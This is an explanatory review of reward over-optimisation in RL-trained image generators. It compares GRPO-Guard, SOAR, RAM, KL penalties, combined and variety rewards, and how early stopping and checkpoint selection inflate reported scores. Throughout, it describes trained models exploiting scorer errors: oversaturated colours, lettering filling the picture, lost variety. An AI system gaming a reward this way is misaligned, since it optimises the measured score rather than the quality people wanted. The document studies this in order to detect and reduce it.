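*GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports both failures in its own Flow-GRPO runs. With text accuracy as the reward, lettering took up more and more of the picture until the rest of the scene had almost disappeared. With PickScore as the reward, the average of three held-out scores rose by 16 per cent over the original model, but faces became nearly identical and body proportions became distorted.

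Training on a learned reward can also lower an unrelated score. In *SOAR*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Flow-GRPO to train the same model on the aesthetic score. After 5,000 steps, the aesthetic score had risen from 5.36 to 5.87, while CLIPScore had fallen from 0.285 to 0.277. The drop is only 2.8 per cent, and the comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, but one would expect a drop when the reward doesn't depend on the prompt.

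SOAR trains on existing images without calling a scorer during training. It takes one denoising step with the current model, adds noise to the result and teaches the model to return from there to the original image. When trained on 3,725 images with aesthetic scores of at least 6.8, the model reached an aesthetic score of 5.94 without lowering CLIPScore. Qin and colleagues argue that the method cannot hack a reward because it has none. However, the training images were selected by aesthetic score, so the model could still learn features that the score overrates. SOAR also updated all the model's weights, while Flow-GRPO trained only a small added set, so SOAR's higher aesthetic score may not be due to the training objective alone.

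### A held-out reward that misses the damage

The clearest measurements of lost variety come from Passaro and colleagues. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with RAM, a newer method that applies the flow-matching loss to the model's own images and weights each image by its advantage. The reward was GenEval, so ImageReward was a held-out check. They measured variety as the average distance between images generated for the same prompt, using DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgements of visual similarity.

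In the first 30 training steps, ImageReward rose from 0.84 to 1.12 on GenEval prompts, while variety fell from 0.302 to 0.179. On DrawBench prompts, ImageReward rose from 0.86 to 1.03 and variety fell from 0.274 to 0.186. From step 120, ImageReward on the GenEval prompts stayed between 1.19 and 1.23, and variety was about half its original value.

ImageReward could not have revealed the loss of variety because it rates one image at a time. A model that produces the same excellent picture from every starting noise still gets an excellent average score. The same is true of PickScore, HPSv2 and every other score that rates images individually, however well it matches human judgement. A held-out reward is therefore weaker evidence here than it was for Diffusion-DPO. There, a fall in the score indicated a problem, although a rise never ruled out a loss of variety.

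### When the trained reward also falls

The reward being optimised does not always keep rising. Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, which generates images as sequences of tokens rather than by denoising, on several rewards for about 3,000 steps. They plotted only the first 1,200 steps of the HPS run because its metric values began to collapse soon afterwards.

Passaro and colleagues saw the GenEval score collapse under a strong KL penalty. At a RAM penalty strength of 4, the score on test prompts peaked between steps 170 and 240 in all three runs and then declined. With the weakest penalty, it dipped by up to 0.037 below its earlier maximum but always recovered. Text accuracy did not collapse under stronger penalties but levelled off sooner, at 0.950 with a strength of 8 and 0.923 with a strength of 12.

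If the trained reward falls, optimisation is failing even on the score it directly targets. Someone watching only that reward would notice this failure but miss reward hacking.

### Errors in the scoring networks

In 2024, Kim, Jeong and colleagues introduced TIA2, a benchmark that compares reward models with human judgements of how well images match their prompts. The reward models they tested often disagreed with people, and over-optimisation was most noticeable when they trained an image model on a reward that agreed poorly with human judgement. Their remedy, TextNorm, scores each image against both its own prompt and altered versions of that prompt, and gives a high reward only if the image fits its own prompt clearly better. In a human evaluation of text alignment, models trained with TextNorm won twice as often as those trained on the original rewards.

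Comparing prompts does little about errors unrelated to the prompt, such as a malformed hand. Hong and colleagues tested scorers on such errors using 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair were made for the same prompt, but only one had visible artefacts. The table shows how often each scorer gave the clean image the higher score. Accuracy counts a tie as half correct.

| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
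|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |

HPS was only slightly better than chance, and the aesthetic score was worse. DeQA missed nearly half of these flaws, which suggests caution in using it as a check too. The pairs were chosen to test artefacts, so the figures do not measure accuracy on ordinary images. But during training, a model can produce more and more images of the kind that a scorer misjudges.

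The image model's errors came from errors in its reward. Training on HPS produced vivid, oversaturated colours, and training on the object detector produced simple scenes built around the requested objects. With every reward tested, the images still had structural faults, including duplicated limbs, bent tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head.

These failures did not always make the model worse overall. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge images generated from prompts in WISE, a benchmark that requires world knowledge. HPS training raised the scores of the roughly 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro model for prompt consistency, realism and aesthetic quality. With the 7-billion-parameter version, it raised aesthetic quality from 0.553 to 0.653 but lowered realism from 0.547 to 0.475 and consistency from 0.434 to 0.416. One explanation is that a weak generator can still improve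 by following a crude reward, while a stronger one has less room to improve and is more easily made worse.

### Updates that clipping fails to limit

Wang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training algorithm. Clipping should limit updates towards images with high rewards, including those the scorer overrates, but it never did so in their Flow-GRPO runs because the ratio $\rho$ never exceeded $1+\varepsilon$. At the last denoising step, many ratios fell below $1-\varepsilon$.

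The formula for a Gaussian explains the imbalance. Let $d$ be the distance between the current and old models' predictions for a step, divided by the amount of random noise in that step. Then

$$\log\rho = -\tfrac12 d^2 - d\,\xi,$$

where $\xi$ is a random number from a standard normal distribution. The logarithm has a negative average, and the share of ratios above 1 shrinks as the models move apart. It is about 31 per cent when $d$ is 1, 16 per cent when $d$ is 2 and 2 per cent when $d$ is 4. As a result, few ratios reach the upper limit, and updates towards high-scoring images continue at full strength.

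The average log-ratio is negative for any two different distributions, including those of language models, because it is minus a KL divergence. Wang and colleagues nevertheless present this as a difference from language models. The effect is probably larger for images because one denoising step changes thousands of values at once, and all their differences contribute to $d$.

The GRPO-Guard method adds $\tfrac12 d^2$ back to the logarithm, which centres it on zero, and rescales it so that the same limits work at every noise level. It also reweights the denoising steps. In Flow-GRPO, the gradients at different steps differed in size by a factor of about 20, so a few steps dominated training. The reweighting reduced this factor to about 2.5.

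The next table compares runs of equal length. The held-out average combines HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, scaled so that the original model scores 1. The baselines are Flow-GRPO for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and DanceGRPO, a similar method, for FLUX.1-dev.

| Model and reward | Trained score, baseline | Trained score, GRPO-Guard | Held-out average, baseline | Held-out average, GRPO-Guard |
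|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5, GenEval | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SD 3.5, text accuracy | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| SD 3.5, PickScore | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev, text accuracy | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

GRPO-Guard reached almost the same rewards with less damage in every case. People also preferred its image quality when they compared 100 pairs of images for each of the GenEval and text tasks. In a separate test on text accuracy, correcting only the average of the log-ratio slowed the decline in held-out quality, which supports the explanation.

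Faulty clipping cannot be the whole cause. Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained on GenEval still lost 11 per cent of its held-out average with the repaired clipping. RAM has no ratio to clip, yet the variety of its images on GenEval prompts fell by about 41 per cent within 30 steps. Clipping also limits each update relative to the model that generated the current images, and that model changes during training, so a long series of permitted updates can still take the model far from the original. Wang and colleagues say that their method cannot remove reward hacking caused by the reward model's own errors.

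### What a KL penalty costs

In Gao and colleagues' experiments with language models, a KL penalty acted much like early stopping. Liu and colleagues report that the two are not equivalent for Flow-GRPO. With a suitable penalty, the model kept its image quality and reached the same reward as without one, but training took longer.

Their results table supports this, since both GenEval runs scored 0.95 while DeQA differed by more than a point. But the comparison is not conclusive, because the run without a penalty might have reached 0.95 well before the checkpoint they evaluated, when its images were still good. A stricter test would compare the runs at the first checkpoint where each reaches a given reward.

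Passaro and colleagues compared their runs this way. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at the first checkpoint to reach a text accuracy of 0.96, averaged over three runs. Drift is the FID between the trained and original models' images, calculated separately for each prompt. The runs in the last two rows also used rewards for variety, which are explained below.

| Method | Penalty strength | Training steps | Drift | Variety | ImageReward |
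|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 0 | 0 | 0.258 | 1.00 |
| RAM | 2 | 67 | 219 | 0.128 | 0.55 |
| RAM | 4 | 123 | 138 | 0.185 | 1.06 |
| RAM | 5 | 137 | 137 | 0.192 | 1.04 |
| RAM with DreamSim reward | 5 | 143 | 136 | 0.224 | 1.01 |
| RAM with distance reward | 4 | 153 | 125 | 0.197 | 1.06 |

With the weakest penalty, the model had already lost half its variety when it first reached a text accuracy of 0.96. Stopping sooner would have lowered text accuracy. Stronger penalties led to the same accuracy with much less damage, so at least in this experiment, early stopping could not replace a stronger penalty. The penalty roughly doubled the number of training steps.

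The benefit was smaller on GenEval. At a score of 0.95, raising the penalty strength from 1 to 3 increased variety from 0.163 to 0.184, still well below the original model's 0.302. At a strength of 4, not every run reached 0.95. A penalty is therefore useful only within a limited range of strengths, and finding that range requires several runs.

The supplement to *GRPO-Guard* also reports that a KL penalty substantially slowed Flow-GRPO's progress on text accuracy. Combining the penalty with repaired clipping gave higher held-out scores than the penalty alone. Liu and colleagues still saw occasional reward hacking on certain prompts with a penalty.

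### Combining rewards

If each scorer makes different mistakes, training on several at once should make any single mistake harder to exploit. Hong and colleagues tested this by combining HPS with an object detector. They also built ArtifactReward, in which the reward is the probability that a general vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. They automatically refined the wording of the question using about 200 labelled images.

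The refined question includes instructions to look for irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and to ignore deliberate artistic effects. With this question, the vision-language model identified the clean image in the 202 pairs with an accuracy of 0.80. The wording was tuned on similar images, so the WISE results for the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro model are a better test.

| Training reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
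|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Object detector | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| HPS and object detector | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| All three | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

Combining HPS with the object detector did better than either reward alone on all three measures, but the researchers found that the images were still oversaturated and still had structural faults. Adding ArtifactReward greatly improved realism but lost most of the gain in aesthetic quality. Part of that loss may be harmless, because exaggerated colours had helped to raise the aesthetic score.

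Training on more rewards can still reduce variety. Passaro and colleagues compared two models trained with DiffusionNFT, another reinforcement-learning method, one only on GenEval and the other also on PickScore and related preference scores. The second model had much higher ImageReward scores (1.48 compared with 1.23 on GenEval prompts) but lower variety (0.102 compared with 0.109). It also drifted further from the original model by both measures used, although one of them barely differed on GenEval prompts. The added rewards all score images individually, so none of them rewards variety.

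Each additional scorer also has to rate every image generated during training. According to figures that Passaro and colleagues collected from other papers, DiffusionNFT trained 24 times as fast as Flow-GRPO with GenEval alone and 2.28 times as fast with several rewards. The tenfold difference indicates only roughly how much extra scorers slow training, because the figures come from separate papers and the model trained with several rewards was learning more than one task.

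### Rewarding variety

Passaro and colleagues make variety part of the reward. Their DreamSim version gives each image a bonus for differing from the other images made for the same prompt. A second version compares images in the model's own compressed format, and its bonus is

$$b(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p_\theta}\big[D(x,x')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{ref}}}\big[D(x,y)\big],$$

where $D$ is a power of the distance between two images. The first term favours images unlike the model's other outputs, and the second favours images close to what the original model would produce. The program adds the bonus to the image's advantage, so it works even when the main reward has no gradient.

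In the text-accuracy experiment, the DreamSim bonus raised variety from 0.192 to 0.224 at the same penalty strength, with almost no change in drift. The distance bonus reduced drift from 138 to 125. Among models that reached 0.96 on GenEval, the DreamSim bonus raised variety from 0.174 to 0.225, still well below the original 0.302.

The bonuses changed the time per training step by less than a tenth, but total training time can be longer because learning may take more steps. With a penalty strength of 2, RAM reached a GenEval score of 0.95 in an average of 143 steps without the DreamSim bonus and 197 with it, which made the run about 40 per cent longer. The distance bonus also pulls the model towards the original model's images, so it can preserve that model's biases as well as its variety.

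Both experiments used rule-based rewards. A model trained on PickScore or HPS might respond differently, because it could earn the variety bonus by producing many different pictures that all exploit the same error in the scorer.

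## Early stopping and what it conceals

Researchers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Early stopping means ending a run before its planned end, or finishing it and keeping an earlier checkpoint. It is the simplest response to over-optimisation because it leaves the loss, the reward and the data unchanged. But it makes a published score depend on how the researchers chose the checkpoint as well as on how they trained the model.

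### How researchers choose

The simplest rule is to fix the number of training steps in advance and keep the last checkpoint. This prevents researchers from picking a checkpoint that scored well by chance, but the right number of steps varies with the learning rate, $\beta$, the batch size and the model. Some researchers instead look at sample images and stop when the images get worse. This can catch artefacts that no score measures, but another group cannot easily repeat it, and researchers may be more patient with their own method than with a competitor's.

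A third rule keeps the checkpoint with the highest validation reward. If the network that computes this reward also supplied the training reward, the rule favours the checkpoint that best exploits the network's errors. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss takes less compute because it requires no image generation, but the loss can be a poor predictor of image quality.

Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, stopped AlignProp at the seventh epoch for rewards such as the aesthetic score. That score ignores the prompt and comes from a fairly small dataset, so pushing it too high can make the images stop matching their prompts. They give no rule for finding the equivalent stopping point in another run. Their main reward table, however, reports results after 100 epochs, when AlignProp had an aesthetic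 score of 8.71 on animals that did not appear in training, compared with 5.64 for the original model and 6.82 for DDPO. These scores do not show whether the pictures still contain the right animals. They also do not say which of the paper's other results use the seventh-epoch model.

How soon training must stop also depends on the method. When Prabhudesai and colleagues passed the gradient through every denoising step, the model was producing the same image for every prompt within two epochs. They avoided this collapse by randomly varying how many steps the gradient passed through.

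*Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* compares methods at different points in training. Its own method, DAV, searches for high-reward images and then trains the model to produce them. DAV-KL adds a penalty for drift. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the aesthetic score with 40 animal prompts and three random seeds. They reported results for DAV, DAV-KL and a baseline called TDPO after 100 epochs, but for DDPO and DRaFT they used the last checkpoint before over-optimisation. Variety in the table is the average visual distance between generated images.

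| Method | Checkpoint | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 5.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| DDPO | Last before over-optimisation | 6.83 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| DRaFT | Last before over-optimisation | 7.22 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| TDPO | Epoch 100 | 6.78 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| DAV | Epoch 100 | 8.04 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| DAV-KL | Epoch 100 | 6.99 | 1.13 | 0.58 |

The table's caption does not define when over-optimisation begins. Judging by ImageReward, it had already begun at the selected DDPO and DRaFT checkpoints, which scored far below the original model. ImageReward also varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.01 for DDPO and 0.64 for DRaFT, so some of these runs must have degraded much more than others.

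A baseline's last checkpoint before collapse has nearly the highest aesthetic score it can reach, but its other scores have already fallen. An earlier checkpoint would probably have had a lower aesthetic score and a higher ImageReward. This choice affects the comparison between DDPO and DAV-KL less because their aesthetic scores are close. DAV-KL's ImageReward is 0.86 higher, although the spread between DDPO's seeds makes the size of that gap uncertain. The paper also plots the scores throughout training, showing the sharp declines that the table leaves out.

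### A training length set in advance

*ReDiF* (Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee, 2025) describes its stopping rule more explicitly. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a fast image generator to imitate a slower one. The reward is the similarity between the two generators' finished images, measured by frozen networks such as CLIP. This reward stayed high or kept rising after the images had stopped improving, so the researchers decided against using it to choose when to stop training.

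They instead measured FID on a small set of images, using inputs kept out of both training and the final evaluation. They used this measurement once to set the training length, then reported the last checkpoint for every method. They trained a fast version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 20 epochs and a model that makes 64×64-pixel images for 100. When they continued one Stable Diffusion run to 50 epochs, the images remained stable for a few epochs past the 20-epoch limit and then deteriorated, showing structured artefacts by epoch 35.

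This procedure keeps selection separate from testing, but a training length that suits one method may not suit another. On the 64-pixel images, ReDiF's FID had levelled off by about epoch 100. SiDA, a competing method for training fast generators, first got worse than its starting point and later recovered.

| Epoch | ReDiF | SiDA | Difference in FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.6 | 35.4 | 16.8 |
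| 200 | About 18 | About 21 | About 3 |

ReDiF was ahead at every epoch measured, but its lead over SiDA was more than five times as large at epoch 100 as at epoch 200. Tighkhorshid and colleagues publish the curves and warn that stopping SiDA near its worst point gives a model no better than the one it started from. They did not repeat the comparison over time for Stable Diffusion, where they expect longer training to shrink or reverse ReDiF's advantage.

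### Stopping by the validation loss

The clearest test of validation loss as a stopping rule comes from language models. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained several models with DPO and measured how often their answers beat the initial model's on AlpacaEval 2. The win rate rose during the first few epochs and then dropped substantially. The checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss had a lower win rate than the best checkpoint.

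They conclude that early stopping is not an effective way to avoid the decline. Their result supports only the narrower claim that evaluation loss is a bad signal for deciding when to stop. Stopping based on win rates for a separate set of prompts might have produced a better checkpoint.

The validation loss can fall for too long, but it can also start rising too soon. Suppose a model ranks three of four held-out pairs correctly, with scaled margins of 1, and ranks the fourth incorrectly, with a margin of −1. The average DPO loss is 0.563. If further training triples every margin, the loss rises to 0.799, even though the model still ranks the same pairs correctly, because the loss on the fourth pair increases by more than the combined loss on the other three decreases. The loss alone doesn't show whether the images improved or deteriorated in the meantime.

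Barla and colleagues propose PEPO, a method that makes the choice of epoch less critical. It divides the preference data among several small sets of added weights, each of which produces a separate model. When generating an answer, it favours responses that have a reasonable probability under all the models. With three models for Llama-3.1-8B and two for each of the 7-billion-parameter models, the win rate rose and then stabilised. Using more than two for the 7-billion-parameter models lowered performance, because each was then trained on less data.

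### Damage that begins before the peak

Early stopping can only choose among the checkpoints from a training run. If text alignment falls while the preference score is still rising, there may be no checkpoint where both are at their best.

*Aligning One-Step Generative Models with Reward-Weighted Transport Distillation* (Wang, Cheng and Ying, 2026) compares ways of training models that generate an image in a single step. With HPSv2 as the training reward, DRaFT and FAV, which both follow the reward's gradient, produced heavily stylised images and added spurious trees to the reflection in a lake scene. The paper also reports that methods using the reward's gradient made the models worse at tasks outside the reward's domain. Stopping training sooner might have reduced the damage, but nobody can tell from the final images alone whether an earlier checkpoint combined a high reward with realistic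 images.

Passaro and colleagues found that variety had already fallen sharply after 30 training steps, while ImageReward was still rising. Stopping when ImageReward peaked would therefore not have prevented most of the loss of variety.

A different objective or a drift penalty changes the series of models that training produces, which early stopping cannot do. This may be why Flow-GRPO reached the same GenEval score with and without a KL penalty, but kept much better image quality with it.

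### Each score has its own best checkpoint

Even when nothing collapses, the best checkpoint can depend on the score. *CANDOR* reports three checkpoints from one run on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Its reward measures how much the prompt helps the model denoise its own image, so none of the scores below was a training target.

| Iteration | GenEval | Text accuracy | CLIPScore | PickScore | ImageReward |
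|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.687 | 0.626 | 0.284 | 22.37 | 0.91 |
| 1,040 | 0.715 | 0.701 | 0.288 | 22.54 | 1.07 |
| 1,520 | 0.703 | 0.722 | 0.286 | 22.59 | 1.07 |
| 2,000 | 0.706 | 0.704 | 0.285 | 22.56 | 1.09 |

The GenEval score, which measures whether pictures contain the right objects, is highest at iteration 1,040, text accuracy at 1,520 and ImageReward at 2,000. Reporting the best value of each score would give a GenEval score of 0.715, a text accuracy of 0.722 and an ImageReward of 1.09, but no single one of these checkpoints achieves all three. The main results don't have this problem because every score comes from iteration 2,000.

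The differences between the checkpoints are small enough that chance could explain some of them. The GenEval score comes from 2,212 images, four for each of 553 prompts. If the images were independent, a score near 0.7 would have a standard error of about 0.01, roughly the same as the gap between the best and worst checkpoints. The run also used only one training seed, so another run might put the peaks in a different order. But all three checkpoints beat the original model on every score, so the improvement does not depend on which one the researchers chose.

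### Why the best score is too high

Choosing the highest of several noisy measurements gives an optimistic result. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and each measured score is the true mean plus independent, normally distributed noise. The highest score, which the rule always selects, exceeds the true mean by about 1.54 standard deviations of the noise on average.

For $n$ checkpoints, the expected excess in standard deviations is

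$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z_1,\dots,Z_n)\big] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\; n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz.$$

Here $\varphi(z)$ is the density of the standard normal distribution, and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability of a value below $z$. The largest of the $n$ measurements is $z$ when one of them equals $z$ and the other $n-1$ are lower.

The next table shows this for win rates on 400 prompts. If each checkpoint is as good as the original model, its true win rate is 50 per cent, and its measured win rate has a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points.

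| Checkpoints compared | Expected excess in standard deviations | Expected best win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 51.4% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 52.9% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 53.9% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 54.7% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 55.6% |

If the best of ten checkpoints is selected, a training method that achieved nothing would appear to win on nearly 54 per cent of prompts instead of 50. Using four times as many prompts would halve that excess.

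The noise is rarely independent across checkpoints. If researchers test every checkpoint on the same prompts with the same starting noise, an unusually easy set of prompts raises all the scores. This shared error does not affect which checkpoint comes first. If the correlation between errors is 0.75, the expected excess for ten checkpoints falls by half, to 0.77 standard deviations.

The bias can favour one method over another. A researcher might compare the best of 20 checkpoints of a new method with a single released checkpoint of an older one. If the two methods are equally good and the noise is independent, the new one will score higher by an average of 1.87 standard deviations of the noise. Trying several learning rates or penalty strengths and reporting the best result has the same effect.

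Barla and colleagues choose the best epoch for PEPO and two other methods using AlpacaEval 2, then report the final win rates on the same test. On Mistral-7B, PEPO's win rate was 87.2 per cent, against 82.8 and 72.4 per cent for the others. On Llama, it was 76.1 per cent, against 70.7 and 69.7 per cent. Choosing the epoch this way probably accounts for little of these gaps, because all three methods benefit from it and the standard errors are only 1.2 to 1.6 points. But the peak win rates are likely to be slightly too high, and they can't be used to tell which methods would have stayed at that level with further training.

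Researchers can also design a comparison so that selection bias favours the baseline. To test whether stronger classifier-free guidance could match its training method, *CANDOR* gives the original model the best of five guidance strengths for each score, chosen on the test prompts, while the trained model uses one fixed strength. The trained model still has higher text accuracy, at 0.704 compared with 0.644, so selection bias cannot explain the difference. On GenEval the scores are closer, at 0.706 compared with 0.690, and the paper describes the two as comparable.

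The usual remedy is to choose the checkpoint with one set of prompts and report its score on another. Cheng Xian and colleagues did this for caption training. The luck that helped a checkpoint win on the first set does not carry over to the second, so selection does not inflate the second score. But a second set of prompts does not correct errors in the scoring network. If PickScore scores a certain style too highly, it will do so on both sets.

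### Two curves with similar peaks

Reporting the best checkpoint can also make two very different objectives look alike. The following ImageReward scores are invented.

| Training steps | Objective A | Objective B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 500 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 1,500 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

A paper that reported only peak scores would give 0.60 for A and 0.58 for B, so A would appear slightly better. A paper that reported only the checkpoints at step 2,000 would give 0.05 for A and 0.58 for B, so A would look useless. Both would omit the trade-off a developer faces between training time and sensitivity to when training stops. A reaches a good score in a quarter of the steps, but its score falls by 0.15 if training continues for 500 steps past the peak. B's score stays within 0.03 of its peak between 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

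Pipano and colleagues' language-model results show a similar pattern. Comparing peak scores would have put DPO ahead of SquaredPO by less than a point and hidden the steep decline that followed only under DPO. It would also have hidden how Diffusion-SDPO's advantage over plain Diffusion-DPO widened in longer runs.

Peak scores can also hide a lack of progress. An objective whose score stays level for 2,000 steps may be stable because it barely changes the model. Its curve would look reassuring, and only a comparison with the original model would show that training had accomplished little.

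### The case for early stopping

Despite these problems, early stopping is often a sensible choice. It requires no new loss and no extra network during training, and a shorter run saves computation. The main extra work is generating images from each saved checkpoint. Scoring ten checkpoints on 500 prompts, for example, takes 5,000 images.

Early stopping also limits drift, much as a KL penalty did in Gao and colleagues' experiments, because a model that receives fewer updates usually has less opportunity to move away from the reference model. If a simple objective with a well-chosen stopping point produces images as good as a more complicated objective does, developers have little reason to prefer the complicated one.

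Most importantly, a user needs only one good checkpoint. If the developer has tested the released checkpoint on fresh prompts and people like its images, the user has no reason to avoid it just because the model collapses later in training.

The collapse matters more to someone who wants to train a model with the same method, because a stopping point found on one model and dataset may be wrong for another. Tighkhorshid and colleagues found that, with the same rewards, over-optimisation set in later on 64-pixel images than on the 512-pixel images of Stable Diffusion. They attribute the difference to the smaller range of possible images that training has to explore at 64 pixels. Other developers therefore still have to monitor their own runs, even when they have a published epoch to stop at.

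A narrow peak in image quality is also risky when measuring quality is expensive. If developers can afford human ratings for only three checkpoints, they might easily miss the best 500 steps of a 10,000-step run. They can test less often with an objective that keeps quality near its peak as training continues.

### What a fair report would contain

A fair report would show scores throughout training, including after the chosen checkpoint. Besides the training objective, the curves should cover text alignment, variety, drift and at least one image score that was not a training target, because these can peak or decline at different times. *FewStepRL* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) does part of this in its comparison of reinforcement-learning methods for models that generate images in a few steps. It plots scores on held-out GenEval 2 prompts and reports the gap between each new method and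 its baseline at both the baseline's best checkpoint and iteration 400. The first gap assumes ideal early stopping for the baseline, while the second includes any later decline.

The report would also state the selection rule, the number of checkpoints compared and the score used to choose among them. Researchers should apply the same rule to every method, then measure the chosen checkpoints on new prompts with a different scorer. If they decide on the rule before seeing the results, they cannot adjust it to favour their own method.

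Several training seeds are necessary because new prompts cannot correct for a lucky run. When Tighkhorshid and colleagues trained all of a model's weights instead of a small set of added weights, two runs with identical settings ended with FIDs of 18.8 and 25.6. The better run was close to the 19.0 average of runs that trained only the added weights at the same clipping setting, so reporting it alone would have hidden how unreliable full training was. Researchers should also apply the stopping rule to each seed separately and report the steps it selects. If one run peaks at step 400 and another at step 900, a single recommended step will not suit both well.

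Finally, people should compare images from the chosen checkpoint, the original model and the end of the run without knowing which model produced each image. They should see several images for each prompt, since a single image cannot show a loss of variety. The images should also come from training on the reward for which the researchers stopped early. In AlignProp's human study, raters preferred its images to the original model's 79.2 per cent of the time for quality and 65.6 per cent of the time for consistency with the text. But those images came from training on HPSv2, so the study does not test whether stopping at the seventh epoch preserved text alignment when the model was trained on the aesthetic score.
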